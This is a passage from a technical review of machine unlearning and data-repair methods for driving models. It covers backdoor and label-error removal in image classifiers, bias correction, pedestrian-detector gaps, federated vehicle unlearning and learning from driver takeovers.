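Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, developed a method called RELOAD that can work after the developer has deleted the bad examples. At the end of training, the developer saves the gradient of the loss, added up over the whole dataset. To remove some examples later, the developer calculates the same gradient on the retain set and subtracts it:

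gradient on the forget set = saved gradient on all data − gradient on the retain set

This is exact if the loss is a simple sum over examples. RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on the forget set, resets some parameters to random values, and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. It resets the parameters whose forget-set gradient is small compared with their gradient on all the data, on the assumption that a small gradient means the parameter already fits the forget set well. SSD uses almost the opposite rule and shrinks parameters with unusually large squared gradients on the forget set. Both methods have removed backdoors, so researchers may not yet understand which parameters hold the fault.

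On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD achieved high corrected accuracy whenever at least 10% of them were identified. When only 10% were identified, the retain set used for fine-tuning still contained the other 90, and it isn't clear why fine-tuning on them didn't restore the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher removed the backdoor better than RELOAD did but took much longer. Goel and colleagues had found Bad Teacher ineffective, so these results may depend on details of the set-up.

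Newatia and colleagues also describe a version in which the developer corrects the identified examples and returns them to the retain set. The same subtraction then gives a direction away from the old labels and towards the new ones. A developer could use this version with newly drawn boxes.

A developer might know what kind of error is present without having found a single bad training example. Mozafari and colleagues designed CUTS for that case. The developer collects some new images, adds the suspected error on purpose, and briefly trains the faulty model on them to make the fault worse. The change in the parameters shows roughly which way the fault lies, and the developer then moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

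corrected parameters = faulty parameters − k × (worsened parameters − faulty parameters)

In the simple detector, this extra training might change the weight on the white patch from −5 to −7, a difference of −2. With k = 2.5, the corrected weight is −5 − 2.5 × (−2) = 0. If the extra training also lowered the weight on leg-like shapes from 3 to 2.9, the same correction would raise it to 3.25, which could also affect ordinary detection. For backdoors, CUTS uses the smallest k that reduces the attack's success on the new images to 1% or less.

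Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and recovered a large part of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. A carmaker could try something similar with photographs of half-hidden pedestrians, deliberately leaving out the boxes around the pedestrians. But CUTS has so far been an image-classification method, and a carmaker trying to correct for missing boxes could instead label the same photographs correctly and use them for ordinary fine-tuning.

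### Errors found through crashes are not a random sample

Most of the later backdoor and label experiments assume, as Goel and colleagues did, that the identified errors are a random sample of all the errors. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues also corrupted the same images as Goel and colleagues. The results at α = 0.1 therefore apply to a developer who has found a representative tenth of the errors.

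Crashes and complaints produce a different sample of the bad data than random selection would. Suppose annotators left out half-hidden pedestrians in 600 daytime photographs and 400 night photographs. A random sample of 300 of these would contain about 180 from the day and 120 from the night. An investigation that starts from a daytime crash might find 300 daytime photographs and none from the night. α is 0.3 in both cases, but in the second all 400 faulty night photographs remain undetected.

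The stopping rules could make this worse. Potion and REM stop removing the fault when the model no longer gives the identified examples the bad labels, and CUTS adjusts its correction using the simulated examples. If all of these examples are daytime photographs, the method could stop as soon as it has fixed the daytime fault. The developer's measurements would then show success even though the car still failed to detect people at night.

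One result in the Potion study suggests that removal may depend on how well the known samples cover the variety in the bad data. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup tried to remove backdoors on Imagenette with a single known poisoned image. When the patch was always in the same place, this restored accuracy on affected images to 72% of the ideal level. When the patch could be in any corner, using one image had no effect. A single image shows the patch in only one corner, so the method may have had too little information about the others. With random samples of 10% or more, which would normally include every corner, Potion removed the same backdoor almost completely. The test wasn't designed to separate variety from quantity, so it can't show which made the difference.

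Removing a non-random sample of the bad data can sometimes help. In one of the Δ-Influence experiments, removing the few poisoned images that the method traced from a failure was enough to stop the attack. Working backwards from a crash might likewise find the examples that contributed most to it, but there is less reason to expect that removing them would fix related faults that haven't yet caused a crash.

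The benchmark lists were also more accurate than those an automatic audit would produce, since every image on them was bad. Goel and colleagues mention the complication of having correctly labelled images on the list, but didn't study it. If there were many such images, a method that looks for what the flagged images have in common could pick up ordinary features of street scenes.

Random auditing would meet the assumption, but it is slow. A developer who searches a random tenth of the dataset finds about a tenth of the errors at best. At the speed of the KITTI annotators, searching a tenth of a dataset of a million photographs would take about 2,000 hours. Finding the 80% of bad data that retraining needed in the backdoor test would take about 16,000 hours, only 4,000 fewer than searching the whole dataset.

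A developer could still use a smaller random audit to check whether a list built from crashes misses some kinds of faulty photographs. Searching 2,000 random photographs would take about 40 hours and would find about 20 examples if 1% of the dataset has the fault. If eight of those were taken at night and the crash-based list contained only daytime photographs, the developer would know to keep looking for faulty photographs before starting the repair.

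## Experiments with biased data: misleading patterns and missing groups

Correctly labelled data can still contain a misleading pattern. If nearly all the blond people in a set of photographs are women, a model may learn to predict hair colour partly from gender. Deleting well-chosen examples can weaken such a pattern, although other corrections often work about as well. Other datasets have too few examples of some group, such as children at night. Deleting data can't supply the missing examples, and it may remove some of the few that exist.

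### Accurate records that taught a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied patients with asthma that treatment.

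The records contained no errors to delete. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair a neural network that has learned the rule, and each has a weakness. Retraining without the asthma patients would leave the network with no evidence about asthma, so it would probably estimate their risk as average, which is still too low. If the developer removed asthma from the inputs, the network might learn the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. Recording every asthma patient as a death would reverse the rule, but it would treat intensive care as equivalent to death.

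The researchers rejected the neural networks even though they were the most accurate models. The asthma rule could be fixed, but nobody could tell what similar rules the networks had learned. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which gives each input a single weight. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could change the asthma weight by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people can still read and edit. Its risk score is a sum of separate terms:

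risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

They trained it on 9,847 of the original patients, and it learned the asthma rule again. They propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting the term removes the false rule, but the term has to be redrawn for the model to treat asthma as a risk. The size of the increase has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain little information about what happens to asthma patients who don't get intensive care.

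The new model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably learned similar rules about chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

Driving data could mislead a model in the same way. If drivers slow down near schools, accurate crash records might make those streets look safe, and a model trained on them might learn that cars can go faster there. A deep network has no separate "school" term to redraw, but *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024) attempts something similar by making a network forget a feature instead of particular examples. It reports that two measures of bias fell during the process, but a network that ignored schools still wouldn't have learned to slow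 down near them.

### Correcting a model with matched pairs

Later experiments mostly use datasets with a known misleading pattern. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, 94% of the people labelled blond are women. A model that relies on gender to predict hair colour does well on average but badly on blond men. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups, such as blond men and blond women, and report the lowest accuracy among them, called worst-group accuracy.

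In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair in CelebA. The model reached 94.9% accuracy overall but only 47.4% in the worst group. Their method first measures the bias using pairs of images that differ in gender but otherwise match as closely as possible. It then uses influence functions to estimate how much each training image contributed to the bias, and removes the influence of those that contributed most with a Newton step.

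The version they used for their main results doesn't touch the training data. It applies the step to the matched pairs instead:

new parameters = old parameters + sum over pairs of H⁻¹ × (gradient on the common type − gradient on the rare type)

As before, H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The step raises the penalty on blond women and lowers it on blond men. Suppose a simple model's score for "blond" is a × (light hair) + b × (gender), with gender equal to 1 for women and −1 for men. If the model gives a blond woman a probability of 0.9 and a blond man 0.4, the gradients for a and b are −0.1 and −0.1 for the woman, and −0.6 and +0.6 for the man. Subtracting the man's gradients from the woman's gives +0.5 for a and −0.7 for b. Ignoring the Hessian, the step therefore increases a, the weight on hair, and reduces b, the weight on gender.

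On the hair task, changing only the last layer of the network raised worst-group accuracy from 47.4% to 87.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 93.4%. On a second task, predicting whether annotators had called the person attractive, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.6% to 68.2%. Each correction took about three minutes. GroupDRO, a training method that gives the most weight to whichever group has the highest loss, took about eight hours on the hair task and reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy.

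This is good evidence that a quick correction can weaken a misleading pattern, but weak evidence for unlearning, because the main version deletes no training examples. The pairs also gave the model examples of the rare combination, taken from CelebA's test set. On a task with coloured digits, Chen and colleagues did compare the pairs with removing the influence of harmful training examples. Removal raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%, and the pairs raised it to 90.4% in much less time. The starting accuracy matches that of their logistic regression, so this comparison probably involved a simple model, for which influence estimates are most reliable.

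Matched pairs may be hard to produce for street scenes. A developer would need, for example, photographs of the same road with and without a marked crossing, and everything else that affects detection would have to stay the same.

### Choosing which examples to delete

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, provide a more direct test of deletion. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how well a trained model would do on a test image from which training examples it used. Each training example has a positive or negative contribution, and the prediction is their sum. D3M uses these contributions as follows:

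1. For each training example, average its contributions over the validation images in each group.
2. Combine the group averages into one score, giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly. If one group has an average loss of 1.2 and three others have 0.2, the first gets almost half the weight.
3. Delete every training example with a negative score.
4. Retrain the model from scratch on the rest.

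The D3M experiments used two CelebA tasks and two other datasets, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Most Waterbirds images show land birds against land backgrounds or water birds against water backgrounds. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and words such as "not" appear unusually often when the two sentences contradict each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
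|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Random deletion until groups are equal | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| GroupDRO | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

Reweighting keeps the whole dataset but shows the model each group equally often. Last-layer retraining keeps the features the network has learned and trains a new final layer on a small balanced set. Both came close to D3M on most of the tasks, so a developer can often counteract a misleading pattern without deleting any data.

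The age task shows the benefit of deleting selectively. Jain and colleagues arranged the training data so that young women and old men outnumbered young men and old women by 40,000 to 10,000. Balancing the groups by random deletion meant removing 30,000 images. D3M removed only about 10,000 and achieved higher worst-group accuracy. Many images in the categories it scored worst had labelling errors, so part of the gain may have come from removing mislabelled images rather than from weakening the link between age and gender.

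D3M needs group labels only for a small validation set, whereas reweighting and GroupDRO need them for all the training data. A carmaker may not know which group to look for. Jain and colleagues also tested a version without group labels, which identifies test images whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training examples. This version reached between 75% and 84% on the four tasks.

D3M's main drawback for a large driving model is the amount of computation it needs. The team calculated the contributions from 100 models, each trained on half the data, which is equivalent to about 50 full training runs. The method also ends with retraining, so the results don't show whether approximate unlearning of the same examples would work. It may not, because *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that many unlearning methods leave an example's influence in place when similar examples remain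 in the training set, and that even retraining has this problem. When the data contains a misleading pattern, thousands of examples may resemble the deleted ones.

*Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes weighting examples differently instead of deleting them, so that a fairness repair doesn't remove more than necessary. This could suit a planner that has learned to extrapolate its own past motion. A developer could give less weight to uneventful driving, where that shortcut works, and keep sudden stops at full weight. None of these studies tested a planner, and sorting driving logs into groups would be harder than sorting faces by hair colour and gender.

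### Gaps in pedestrian detection

For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs. They labelled the apparent age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and used existing skin-tone labels from one US dataset. In the current (2024) version of the paper, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The average differences by gender (1.2 percentage points) and skin tone (0.4 points) were not statistically significant.

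| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The skin-tone result differs from the one newspapers and magazines reported in 2023. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) announced the first version's findings, and Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* gave the skin-tone gap as 7.52%. In the current version, only three detectors showed a significant overall difference, and they missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. The age gap hardly changed, rising from 19.67% to 20.14%.

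Darkness made everyone harder to detect and roughly doubled the share of adults whom the detectors missed. At night, six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. The published percentages imply that the night photographs contained only 71 labelled children. That is enough to show a large age gap at night, but probably not to show that the gap is wider than in daylight.

The averages also combine very different detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, while PRNet missed 44.7% and 61.3%. The better detector missed far fewer children, but it still missed them five times as often as adults. The tests used single camera images, so these rates don't apply to a car that also has lidar and tracks people over time.

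A shortage of children in the training data may not be the main cause of the age gap. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in photographs. To check the effect of unbalanced data, they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test. The gap remained, so the mix of people in the test didn't create it. Testing the effect of the training data would have required retraining the detectors with more or fewer children.

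In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) also found gaps that a simple shortage of examples doesn't explain. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from European cities and found higher miss rates for people seen from the side, with straight elbows, or with their legs together. Nearly three quarters of the pedestrians in the test data had straight elbows, although the detectors' training data may have had a different mix. People seen from the side are often crossing the road in front of the car, which makes that gap more dangerous.

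Hidden legs led to more missed pedestrians than hidden faces. With Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the study, and a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 6.8 points, while a hidden nose raised it by 2.5. Parked vehicles often hide a pedestrian's legs but leave the head visible.

### Why deletion can't fill the gap

Li and colleagues labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults in the photographs. If a training set had the same proportions, deleting enough adults to make the groups equal would remove 94% of the labelled pedestrians. The detector would lose most of what it could learn about people in general and learn nothing new about children.

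In the Waterbirds experiment, deletion raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.9% to 87.2%, even though the training set had only 56 examples of that group. The model could learn what those birds look like from photographs with the usual background, so deletion only had to weaken its reliance on the background. But a detector trained on few images of children in the dark may not have learned the features it needs to recognize them, so the developer would need more photographs of children at night, or a sensor that works better in the dark.

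### When unlearning makes a gap wider

Removing bad data could make a shortage worse if the errors are concentrated in a small group. Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs of adults at night and 300 of children. Annotators make more mistakes on small figures, so an audit flags 5% of the photographs of adults and 30% of those of children. Deleting the flagged photographs leaves 9,500 of adults and 210 of children. Correcting their labels instead would keep all 300 photographs of children.

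*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, an attempt to make an image model forget a whole group. It measures the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in how often the model gives a particular answer. Two methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten group to zero but widened the gap from 0.73 to 0.97 and 0.96. A third narrowed the gap to 0.53 but left 64.3% accuracy on the group it was meant to forget.

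Some of that widening was unavoidable, since making a model fail on one group increases the difference between groups. The results for the remaining data are more relevant to a carmaker. The method with the highest average accuracy on that data, 82.75%, also did worst on the study's measure of harm passed on to other groups. The paper attributes this to the way the original model represents similar groups, and recommends checking how similar those representations are before unlearning. If a detector represents children much like short adults, an update that weakens its response to some photographs of adults could make it miss more children.

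Planning ahead may reduce the effect. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) used SISA, which trains separate models on shards of the data, to test deletions concentrated in one group. Results were fairer, with no significant loss of performance, when the developer knew which group was likely to lose data and divided the shards accordingly. This would be hard for a carmaker that doesn't yet know where its labelling errors are.

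As with the half-hidden pedestrians, harm to a small group barely shows in overall accuracy. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) removed records of minority subgroups from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. With the paper's own method, which is designed to limit disparities, overall accuracy was 65.2% after removing 5% of the records and 66.1% after removing 20%, so the loss of minority data was not visible in that measure.

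## Evidence from driving models and vehicles in service

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses unlearning to repair a complete driving system, or that tests it on a lidar detector, a model that predicts where other road users will go, or an end-to-end planner. The closest studies remove one car's contribution from a model that many cars train together, or remove vehicle recordings from a small model of traffic speeds. Developers of driving models more often add corrected examples, many taken from moments when a driver had to take over.

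### Removing one car's contribution

In federated training, each car trains a copy of a shared model on its own recordings and sends only the parameter changes to a server. The server averages the changes from all the cars, updates the shared model and sends it out for the next round. The recordings stay in the car, so a developer who wants to remove bad data has to work from the parameter changes.

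Chini, Margaritis and Katsaros (2026), in *CULypso*, designed a method for removing a car whose owner asks for its data to be forgotten, or which an operator no longer trusts. Nearby cars form groups, and one car in each group stores every member's changes. To remove a car, the server takes its share out of the group's average for every round:

corrected group change = (group change − a × removed car's change) / (1 − a)

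Here a is the removed car's share of the group's data. Suppose four cars with equal amounts of data change a parameter by 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the group's average is 3. Removing the last car gives (3 − 0.25 × 9)/0.75 = 1, the average of the other three. The server then restarts from the initial model, replays every round with the corrected changes, and then does some ordinary training.

The replay is only approximate because the other cars calculated their changes from a shared model that already contained the removed car's influence, and they would have sent different changes without it. Chini and colleagues report that, in simulations, their method did about 65% better than FedEraser, an earlier method, on time, server storage and how well it unlearned.

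Someone has to specify which car to remove, so the method can't help a developer who has only seen a failure on the road. Most work on vehicle networks also starts from a request to remove specific data. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) presents unlearning in these networks mainly as a way for vehicles or fleet operators to erase journeys, stretches of sensor data or details about drivers.

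### Starting from a near miss

*Initiating Removal from Operational Symptoms in Federated Vehicular Networks* (Ding, Huang and Duan, 2026) studies the problem closest to the one a carmaker would face. In its example, a car contributes data mislabelled in fog, and the contribution looks normal when it arrives. Many rounds later, a different car has a near miss, and nothing about the near miss identifies the car or the round responsible.

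Their method, ATONE, looks for the responsible contribution as follows:

1. Each car calculates the gradient of the loss on its recent driving, which shows how its errors depend on the parameters. To keep the message short, it reports the gradient only along a few directions in which the shared model has recently moved. Reported near misses get extra weight.
2. The server estimates how much of each past contribution survives in the current model, since later training wears some of it away.
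3. It multiplies what survives by the gradient from the fleet. The score is high if the remains of a contribution are pushing the model towards its current errors.
4. The server slightly weakens suspected contributions in every round. If a score passes a threshold, it sends a few cars a trial model without that contribution. It removes the contribution for good only if the reported error disappears in the trial.

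Ding and colleagues argue that earlier tracing methods measure the influence a contribution once had, and so flag effects that training has already removed. Suppose one contribution moved a parameter by 4, but each later round undoes half of what is left. After three rounds, 0.5 remains. Another contribution moved a different parameter by 1, but each later round undoes 5% of what is left, so about 0.86 remains after three rounds. If errors rise equally fast with both parameters, a score based on remaining influence is higher for the second contribution.

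The trial model also gives some protection against sabotage. A hacked car could report a fake near miss to get another car's accurate data removed, but the server would reject the change because removing that data wouldn't fix any real error.

Ding and colleagues prove that the removal is exact if the loss has constant curvature and is flat in every direction except the few that the cars report on. A deep network is unlikely to meet either condition exactly. If the loss isn't quite flat in those other directions, the possible error grows with the number of rounds since the contribution, so it helps to catch faults early.

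On three driving datasets, ATONE left 43% to 61% less harm than the best competing method in eight of nine settings. The model's usefulness stayed within 0.36 points of a retrained model's. The team also ran the method on small robot cars on a track and measured how long removal took and how much data the cars had to send. These tests are evidence that a near miss can be traced to a bad contribution, but they don't show that a full-size car would have fewer collisions after the removal.

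The method would also work poorly on the missing pedestrian labels, because it looks for one car's contribution over a certain period. If annotators or labelling software had skipped half-hidden pedestrians in every car's recordings, no single contribution would stand out, and removing one would leave the same fault in all the others. Also, when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, there is often no near miss to report.

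### Traffic speeds and other related tasks

*Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (Wang, Rockafellar and Ban, 2025) applies unlearning to models that estimate traffic conditions. The main experiment used a network with about 10,000 parameters to estimate speeds along roughly 490 metres of a California freeway over 15 minutes. The network learned from measurements covering 14% of the places and times, and its estimates also had to fit a traffic flow equation.

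That equation complicates unlearning. An ordinary influence-function update moves the parameters to where training on the remaining data would put them, but the updated model might describe traffic that violates the equation. Wang and colleagues extended the calculation so that the updated model must still satisfy such constraints. They then removed 10% of the training data and compared the update with retraining.

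| Model | Error in estimated speeds | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.65% | 327 |
| Unlearned | 16.68% | 92 |
| Retrained | 14.24% | 332 |

The update achieved about two thirds of the improvement from retraining in a little over a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues write that the retrained model did best on every measure, but in their results the unlearned model followed the traffic equation more closely.

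They also removed a single training example from a simple classifier that tells cars from trucks by how the vehicles speed up and slow down. Retraining changed one of the classifier's two weights from −2.66 to −1.67. The update changed it to −1.87, about 80% of the change made by retraining. Both methods raised accuracy on test vehicles from 93.3% to 95.0%.

Neither experiment tested a repair, because the removed data wasn't faulty. The original network's error was high partly because removing recordings had changed the average speeds that the team compared it with. Network size also limits the method, because the calculation uses the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters. The Hessian has 100 million entries here, but would have about 20 quadrillion for a planner with 140 million parameters.

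Two other studies use data that resembles driving data but test different tasks. *TraceHiding* (2025) removes journeys from a model that classifies recorded journeys, a different task from predicting whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) removes a whole class from a model that labels the regions of a photograph by what they show. A model retrained without dogs labels some dogs as cats or cows, and the unlearned model does the same, which counts as a success by the usual definition. A driving model that had unlearned mobility scooters in this way might label them as something that moves quite differently.

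### How developers learn from takeovers

Many cars with automated driving still rely on a person to take over when the software makes a mistake. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used these takeovers to update an end-to-end driving model. The model has about 140 million parameters and runs in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Ten times a second, it uses seven cameras and lidar to propose 32 paths for the next six seconds, then picks the one it rates highest.

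The car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. About 36% of the takeovers in the raw recordings involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. The team discarded recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, which left 11,162.

These recordings are unreliable examples for the model to copy, because drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong and often react late. For example, the six seconds of recording that start three seconds before a takeover contain three seconds of the model's mistake, then three seconds of the driver's correction. A model trained to copy that path learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

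Ren and colleagues therefore construct better paths for the model to copy:

1. They shift the driver's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. With a two-second shift, the correction in the example starts after one second instead of three. They reject a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its direction by more than 30 degrees.
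2. They add the deployed model's own 32 paths and three randomly altered versions of each. With the recorded path, this makes 134 candidates.
3. They train a second network, the scorer, to rate the candidates in each scene.
4. They replace the recorded path with the best-rated candidate, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher.
5. They continue training the deployed model on the resulting paths, changing only the parts that propose and choose paths.

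The scorer learns from ordinary driving, and from human driving after takeovers, to prefer the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson gets only a tenth of the usual weight. An extra penalty instead teaches the scorer to rate the recorded path below the alternatives:

penalty = log(1 + e^(score of recorded path − typical score of alternatives))

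The penalty is about 2.1 if the recorded path scores 2 points above the typical alternative, and about 0.1 if it scores 2 points below. Calculating it requires knowing that a takeover followed the recorded path, but not which alternative would have been right. The penalty is misleading when the driver took over needlessly, but the scorer can still choose something close to the original plan because the model's own paths are among the candidates.

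Shifting a correction can also create a dangerous path. In two of the four cases the paper illustrates, some shifted paths left the drivable area, so a developer would need to filter the shifted paths before using them.

The limits on replacing paths also helped. With them, the team replaced about 34% of the recorded paths in the seconds before takeovers. Replacing the path at any point in automated driving, whenever a candidate scored higher, raised the share to 78% but lowered the success rate in simulation from 81.4% to 79.4%, a difference of only 12 out of 591 scenes.

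### Results of the takeover training

The team first tested the scorer open-loop, comparing its choices with recordings without letting the model drive. They used 15,202 moments of expert driving with no takeovers. Over six seconds, the scorer's chosen paths averaged 1.56 metres from the expert's, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained only to match recorded paths and 5.00 metres for random choice. The closest available candidate paths averaged 0.33 metres from the expert's, so the scorer often did not choose the closest one. This test evaluated only the scorer, not the updated driving model.

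In the closed-loop test, the updated model drove a simulated car. The team rebuilt 596 difficult scenes from takeovers that they had kept out of training, and a simulator generated new camera and lidar data as the car moved. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including those for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The table gives success rates for the 587 scenes with valid results.

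| Type of scene | Deployed model | Copying the recordings | Using the improved paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

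Failures fell from 171 to 108. Copying the recordings directly helped overall but made the model slightly worse in two types of scene, including the one where it was already weakest. The improved paths raised the success rate in every type of scene, though the model still failed about half the time when it had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic.

The totals don't show how many scenes the update broke. A net gain of 63 could mean that it repaired 63 scenes and broke none, or that it repaired 80 and broke 17. In the simulation, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so a driver behind would not react if the updated model braked earlier than the original. The simulation could therefore miss some new risks and exaggerate others.

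Ren and colleagues report no road test of the updated model. They mention reported on-road improvements from World Engine, a separate project that generates dangerous situations from fleet recordings and trains on them.

One of their simulated scenes resembles the half-hidden pedestrian. A person enters the car's path, and the deployed model brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hits them. The updated model brakes earlier, reaches about 3.8, and slows almost to a stop, so the person can cross. But the team left the model's perception unchanged. The update can make the car respond sooner to someone it has detected, but it would probably do little for a person who is missing from the model's internal representation of the scene. Missing labels would be expected to cause that kind of failure.

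### Keeping the old training data

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tested a similar approach entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. A rule-based program with complete information about the simulated scene replaces the human driver. The program takes over if, for example, it would slow down behind another car and the model hasn't reacted for half a second, or if a collision is less than a second away. It then drives for 2.5 seconds, and the model learns from the program's driving.

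The model in this study writes a short description of what it should do and why before it chooses a path. This lets the team use the second before each takeover, when there is no correct path to copy because the program has not yet driven. They supply only the text for that second, such as a warning to stop to avoid a collision, and the model learns to connect such warnings with earlier braking. Finally, the model practises in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers, where it loses points for collisions and for straying from the program's path.

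After three rounds of this training, the model's driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 out of 100. The score combines how much of each route the car completes with its rule violations. The car completed 73.7% of routes in time and without a violation, up from 64.8%. Success rose from 85.0% to 91.7% on routes that tested emergency braking, but stayed at 50% on routes that tested giving way.

The result most relevant to unlearning is that Gao and colleagues' model performed worst when they left out the old training data. For the stage in which the model copies takeover examples, they tried drawing between 10% and 100% of the samples from takeovers and the rest from the original dataset. Performance peaked at 20%, the share they used, and declined as the share rose further. The original examples seem to preserve skills that the takeover examples don't cover, so a repair that removes many of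 them could harm performance elsewhere.

The original dataset probably had few of the errors that human annotators make, because it came from the same rule-based program, which has perfect information about the simulated scene. The result therefore doesn't show that faulty old data is harmless. If a model had learned to ignore half-hidden pedestrians from a carmaker's old dataset, drawing 80% of the samples from that dataset would keep reinforcing the error.

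Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment than Ren and colleagues, because their program always applies the same rules for taking over, whereas human drivers vary. Ren and colleagues worked with real sensors and real drivers' mistakes, so their results are more relevant to a carmaker. Both teams added corrected examples, as a developer does when relabelling a photograph. Neither team looked for the old examples that had caused a failure or removed any of them, so the studies don't show whether deletion would have worked better or worse.

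Another way to avoid bad demonstrations is to train without copying human drivers. Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that learns by trial and error in simulated traffic built from real recordings. A camera-based model then learns to copy that planner. The part of the model that processes images learns from general-purpose vision models instead of hand-drawn boxes, so a missing box in a driving dataset cannot directly affect it. Blind spots in those vision models could still carry over, as could mistakes in the simulator or rewards.

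On NAVSIM v1, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes, Xiaomi EV reports scores of 95.3 for the camera-based model and 94.8 for the human drivers. A difference that small on a benchmark isn't evidence that the model would drive more safely than people on a real road.

### What fleet updates can reveal

Cars already in service are a harder test of a repair than a simulator is, but outsiders learn much less about these repairs. Most of the incidents under investigation happened after Waymo's school-bus update, which was a warning sign.

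To judge whether an update worked, an investigator would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it, as well as how many times they passed one illegally. Suppose a fleet passes a stopped school bus illegally 10 times in 1,000 encounters before an update and 15 times in 5,000 encounters afterwards. The number of incidents has risen, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.3%. The number of reports also rises when schools and regulators start looking for violations. Even a large fall in the rate would leave some children at risk.

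Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways after the construction-zone incidents provides even less evidence about the cause, because staying off freeways would prevent further incidents of this kind whether the fault lay in the training data, a planning rule or a map.

Companies rarely publish the training examples behind a failure, and the same behaviour can have several causes. A car might pass a stopped school bus because its detector missed the stop sign, because human drivers in the training recordings passed stopped buses, or because a hand-written rule covered too few situations. Without the company's analysis, outsiders can't tell which of these a software update corrected, or whether removing training data would also have corrected it.

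## Tests of a corrected model before release

Before releasing a corrected model, a developer has to check whether the bad data still influences it, whether the dangerous error is gone, and whether anything else has gotten worse. Researchers have built many tests for remaining influence, mostly to protect privacy, but a model can pass them and still fail to detect pedestrians. Tests of the model's driving behavior in traffic are more useful, but no practical amount of road testing can show directly that a very rare failure is rare enough.

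### Is the data's influence gone?

Membership inference is a widely used test. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on, so an auditor tries to guess from a model's confidence whether a particular photograph was in its training data. If the auditor can still tell after unlearning that the photograph was used, some of its influence remains.

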